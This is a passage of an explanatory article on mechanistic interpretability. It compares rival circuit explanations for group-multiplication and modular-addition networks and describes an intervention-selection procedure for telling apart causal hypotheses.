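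A fairer comparison would calculate kappa and run transfer tests on the same circuits, all of similar size and able to perform the task well. It would also vary the inputs and the search method separately to show how much each contributes.

### Shared parts in unrelated tasks

Neither low nor high overlap proves whether two circuits use the same mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models. The researchers found a circuit for every prompt and counted how often its parts recurred in the circuits for other prompts on the same task.

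When the circuits were made of attention heads and MLP blocks, typically 89% of a prompt's circuit consisted of components that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. But these circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit.

Circuits made of single neurons showed the opposite pattern. Only about 4% of a prompt's circuit consisted of neurons that appeared in at least half of the others, but ablating a task's own circuit did 29 points more damage than ablating another task's. (These figures come from one search method. A second method gave similar results for neurons and a gap of 5.4 points for components.)

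The search method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the token that marks the beginning of the text. These components probably support many kinds of processing.

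The shared core in the copying task could also include such general-purpose parts. The induction heads make this less of a worry, because their known function fits the task. Ablating the core on an unrelated task would show how much of it is specific to copying.

### One mechanism or several?

The best evidence for a single mechanism comes from the copying task. The circuits share most of the edges that matter, the edges they don't share help with other kinds of input almost as much as with their own, and the shared heads have a known role in copying. Any of these findings alone would leave more doubt. For example, a circuit that transfers well might be large enough to contain two mechanisms.

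The clearest evidence for several mechanisms comes from the transformers trained to either copy or remember, where the circuits differ in function as well as structure. More than one algorithm can pass a strict causal test in the same XOR network, but this doesn't prove that the network runs two separate procedures, since one set of neurons may supply the intermediate results for both algorithms.

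The question is still open for the Mary-and-John task. Several circuits with few common edges can produce the right name, but they may combine the same components in slightly different ways, or use a shortcut like counting names. A low Jaccard index and a low kappa can't distinguish these possibilities. To claim that two circuits are different mechanisms, a researcher needs to describe what each one computes and find a result that only one of the descriptions predicts.

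## When do two hypotheses conflict, and how has a conflict been settled?

As defined earlier, two hypotheses conflict when they predict different results for the same intervention. If only one of them makes a prediction, they do not conflict, even if they sound incompatible.

Many apparent disagreements are not conflicts in this sense. One researcher may claim that part of a network sorts a list, and another that it does so by repeatedly exchanging neighbours. The second claim implies everything the first predicts. Two hypotheses may also describe different stages, like those about the early and later sites in the logic network, or cover different inputs. A positional mechanism for the ends of a list and a lexical mechanism for the middle are compatible, unless somebody claims that one explains the whole list.

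The two formulas for the logic task did conflict, and researchers decided between them partly by grouping inputs. Other disputes are harder to judge, because researchers often state part of a hypothesis only in words.

### Two explanations of the same networks

One such dispute concerns small networks that multiply permutations. A permutation is a reordering, and five objects have 120 of them. Carrying out permutation x and then permutation y gives a permutation called the product xy. With this operation, the 120 permutations form a group called S5. The network receives x and y and has to pick their product from the 120 possibilities. There are only 14,400 inputs, one for each ordered pair of permutations.

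The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron i adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and a function called ReLU replaces negative sums with zero. The result then raises or lowers the logit of each possible answer z:

logit(z) = bias(z) + Σ u_i(z) × ReLU( l_i(x) + r_i(y) ).

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained these networks through representations. A representation ρ assigns each permutation a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the permutations. For S5, we can use 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates. None of them changes the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so we can remove that direction and keep 4 × 4 matrices. This smaller representation can't be split further, so it is called irreducible. Another irreducible representation assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of exchanges and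 −1 to those that take an odd number.

In their account, the network looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) and multiplies them to get ρ(xy). It then compares this product with every possible answer z by computing the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹). For the 4 × 4 representation, this trace is the number of objects that xy and z send to the same place, minus 1. It reaches its maximum of 4 only if z is the right answer.

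In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Using only this part of the logits reduced the test loss by 70%. The tables of weights that encode x and y had 17 independent dimensions out of a possible 120: 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign. The researchers also reported that they could extract the product matrix from the hidden layer.

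Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside the group. Each of the cosets that matter most here contains all the permutations that send a certain object to a certain place.

Take a neuron that checks whether the product sends object 1 to place 5. The first permutation sends object 1 to some place, and the second sends the contents of some place to place 5. The product passes the check if those two places are the same. The neuron gives places 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first permutation, and the opposite values for the second:

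| x sends object 1 to | y sends to place 5 the contents of | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| place 2 | place 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| place 2 | place 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 |
| place 4 | place 2 | −2 − 2 = −4 | 0 |

The neuron doesn't detect the mismatch in the last row, but a second neuron with the signs reversed does. If both neurons are at zero, the product sends object 1 to place 5. Checking all 25 combinations of object and place identifies the product.

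In 128 networks for S5 and 100 for S6, over 99% of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets, and most of them were almost perfectly constant within each coset. Removing the neurons without this property left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Stander and colleagues then intervened on all 128:

| Intervention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the tables for x and y | 1% |
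| Reverse the sign of one input's numbers | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, with a lower loss |

These results fit the coset account. The two numbers have to cancel, so reversing one does harm unless the other is reversed too. Taking the absolute value even helps, because a single neuron then detects every mismatch.

### Was it a conflict?

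Much of the evidence fits both accounts. The number of these cosets that contain both xy and z equals the number of objects that the two permutations send to the same place. This number is also the trace plus 1, so counting cosets and multiplying matrices can produce the same pattern of logits. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

They did disagree about the hidden layer. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication there, except for the 1 and −1 of the sign representation. The interventions above don't settle this, because Chughtai and colleagues hadn't specified how ReLU neurons would multiply two matrices. Their account therefore made no definite prediction about replacing ReLU with the absolute value. Stander and colleagues reasonably counted the result in favour of cosets, since the coset account explains it, but the result doesn't contradict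 Chughtai and colleagues' account.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly. Each neuron's weights come from a single irreducible representation and are also constant on cosets. But neither team explained how the neurons work together. For example, many choices of numbers cancel on the right coset, but some would make the network useless because they nearly cancel elsewhere too.

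The missing structure is a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only exchange with one another. For the 4 × 4 representation of S5, there are five such vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. (For four objects, they are the corners of a tetrahedron.) Up to scaling, each neuron uses two vectors b and b′ from the set and a fixed vector a:

l(x) = b · ρ(x)a, r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′, u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′.

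The matrices can only turn b into another of the five vectors, so l(x) has at most five values, which explains the cosets. There is at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs (b, b′), and a is the same for all of them. When we add up the neurons, the logit of z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity permutation if z is correct. The idealised network therefore treats all inputs alike and gets them all right if it gets any one right.

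This account also explains a puzzling result from the 2023 work. S5 has two irreducible representations with 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learn the second much less often than the first. The smallest set for the second has ten vectors instead of five, so a complete circuit for it needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove how accurate a network is. A program reads the network's weights and does the following:

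1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Find the smallest margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to any other.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's margins can fall short of the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin from step 2 exceeds the limit from step 3.

If the idealised network puts the right answer ahead by at least 10, and the real network can fall short of that by at most 6, then the right answer is still ahead by at least 4 in the real network. If the shortfall could be 12, we can't conclude anything, and the input doesn't count towards the guarantee. A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false, because the program compares the explanation with the actual weights.

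Trying every input gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation is useful only if it saves work. This one does because all inputs are equivalent in the idealised network, and step 2 therefore needs only one run.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and compared three ways of checking them:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
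| Proof from the combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Proof from the coset account | 0% | not reported with the others |

The 50.4% is an average of two very different groups of networks. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half of all the networks.

Wu and colleagues found two common departures from their account among the failures. In some networks, the vector a varied between neurons. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, so training may have stopped at a poor solution. Other networks had no neuron for some of the pairs (b, b′). When the researchers left out every network with either fault, 55% remained, with an average guarantee of 91.7%. The faulty networks must therefore have contributed almost nothing to the overall average, and about ten of the remaining networks also fell short of 95%.

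All the networks, including the faulty ones, had the properties that the two earlier teams described. This settles the dispute over individual neurons for these networks, but the account of how the neurons combine covers only about half of the networks.

### What a proof adds to an intervention score

The proof covers every input, whereas an intervention score is usually an average over a sample. Using proofs to compare explanations also favors those that simplify the network. A hypothesis that every detail matters can score 100% under causal scrubbing, but a proof based on it would be no faster than trying every input.

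Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which they knew the coset explanation couldn't hold. The results went in the same direction as in the original experiments. Different results from the original interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the results Stander and colleagues got were weak evidence for it.

A failed proof is weak evidence too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their 0% guarantee for the coset account may partly reflect how they translated the account into a program. They had to assume the worst about everything the account left open. A successful proof guarantees right answers only on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't show what the network will do after a swap.

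Later work has focused on how such networks learn. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks that square their sums instead of applying ReLU, trained on the full multiplication table. They proved that each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). Its weights also take a rank-one form, so two vectors specify them, as a and b do above. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes networks that learn the representations one at a time. These results support the role of representations, but He and colleagues' theorem doesn't require the special sets of vectors that produce cosets, and it doesn't cover ReLU.

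### The clock and the pizza

A similar dispute concerns modular addition, where sums wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers modulo 59. The networks place the numbers around several circles, each with a different spacing.

In the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires it to multiply their coordinates. In the pizza algorithm, it averages the two points and determines which slice of the circle their midpoint is in. For one circle, the logits for an answer c are

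clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 with this circle alone.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether two trained networks used the clock or the pizza algorithm by removing all but one circle from each. One network had fixed attention and the other had the usual learnable attention. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. With one circle left, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.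 They concluded the fixed-attention network used the pizza algorithm and the other used the clock.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 23 is the only number from 0 to 34 that leaves 3 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 7. In the networks, each circle favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and several circles together single one out. The paper accepts that the networks differ at a lower level, so its claim is compatible with two algorithms, which it describes in less detail.

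Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) contradict the earlier work more directly in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each kind, and looked at the values that enter the neurons after attention. Both networks spread the input pairs over a disc, as the pizza account predicts. The clock account predicts that all pairs with the same sum land on the same point of a circle.

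They also proved a theorem about neurons that add a wave in a to a wave in b. If the two waves have the same phase in every neuron, the values for one circle form the pizza's disc. If the phases are independent, they form a torus, the surface of a ring. The clock's circle is impossible in either case. In hundreds of trained networks, the phases nearly matched under both kinds of attention, though the small difference between the two kinds was statistically significant.

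The theorem applies only to the extent that real neurons have this additive form. A shared disc in one layer also doesn't by itself explain why the two networks responded differently when they had only one circle left. We could test the disputed step with 1 + 1 and 4 + 10, which both equal 2 on a 12-hour dial. The test would copy the values entering one circle's neurons from a run on 4 + 10 into a run on 1 + 1. Under the clock account, nothing should change, because both pairs are at the same point, but under the pizza account, the midpoint moves from the rim to the centre and the circle stops favouring any answer.

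### Choosing interventions on which rivals disagree

With two hypotheses, a researcher can often find such a swap by hand. For longer lists, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, propose an automatic procedure:

1. List every candidate hypothesis that fits the observations so far.
2. Give each intervention a cost, such as the number of variables it changes, and set a maximum cost R.
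3. Find the cheapest intervention on which two of the remaining candidates disagree.
4. Carry it out on the network and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
5. Repeat until no intervention that costs R or less separates the remaining candidates.

Several candidates may remain at the end, but they all make the same predictions within the cost limit.

Four theorems support the procedure. The first shows why interventions are necessary. If two candidates fit every possible observation but disagree on 60% of interventions, any method that uses only observations will be wrong on at least 30% of interventions, on average, for one of the candidates. The second guarantees that if the truth is on the initial list, the procedure never discards it, and the remaining candidates predict the network's response to every intervention within the limit. Researchers can check the stopping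 condition without knowing the truth.

The third theorem gives a lower bound on the number of interventions. If the interventions have yes-or-no results and can separate the candidates into C groups, every method needs at least log₂ C of them, rounded up, in the worst case. The fourth extends the guarantee to noisy observations by also keeping candidates that fit slightly less well than the best one. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

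Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on networks that take three handwritten digits as input, each in red or green. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. The first digit is a pointer. If it is small, it selects the left digit, and if it is large, it selects the right one. The network must classify the selected digit as large or small. In the images available for observation, every large digit is red and every small one is green, so a network could classify them all correctly from colour alone.

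Each digit has its own unit in the network, which outputs 1 or 0. There are four possibilities for what a unit detects:

| The unit outputs 1 if the digit is | Large and green | Small and red |
|---|---|---|
| large | 1 | 0 |
| red | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 |
| either | 1 | 1 |

With three digits, this gives 4³ = 64 candidate hypotheses, all of which agree on every observed image. Suppose the pointer selects a large red 9. We can recolour the 9 green and, in a separate intervention, replace the original 9 with a small red digit. The two results identify one row of the table. Two interventions for each of the three digits make six in total, which equals log₂ 64.

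The researchers audited 50 networks on 50 images each. When each intervention could change at most two variables, the procedure never needed more than six interventions. On average, these changed 8.6 variables in total, compared with 25.9 for randomly chosen interventions with the same stopping rule. Whenever the 64 candidates included the true one, the final predictions were right for every permitted intervention.

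The observations alone would have been misleading. Networks trained only on images where colour matched size were right on 100% of new images of the same kind, but the intended hypothesis, that their units detect size, incorrectly predicted the results of 52% of the permitted interventions.

In a second version, the colour varied continuously from green to red, so there were infinitely many candidates. On average, the procedure took 13.6 interventions per image to bring all the remaining predictions within 0.05 of the network's output.

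### If the truth is not on the list

The guarantee fails if none of the candidates is true. To show this, Khanzadeh and colleagues built ten networks in which the unit for the pointer had no effect, because the output depended on a second, separate reading of the pointer. All 64 candidates wrongly implied that overwriting the pointer's unit could change the answer. Because the candidates did not differ on this point, the procedure never tested it. When the permitted interventions included overwriting units, every run on these networks ended with a false guarantee.

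Random interventions are useful here because they don't depend on the candidates disagreeing. Twenty of them exposed 93% of the false guarantees, and 69% in the continuous version.

These networks were also unusually easy to test, because the researchers had given each digit a single unit. In most networks, a researcher would first have to learn an alignment for each candidate, and a flexible alignment could let a false candidate pass the test.
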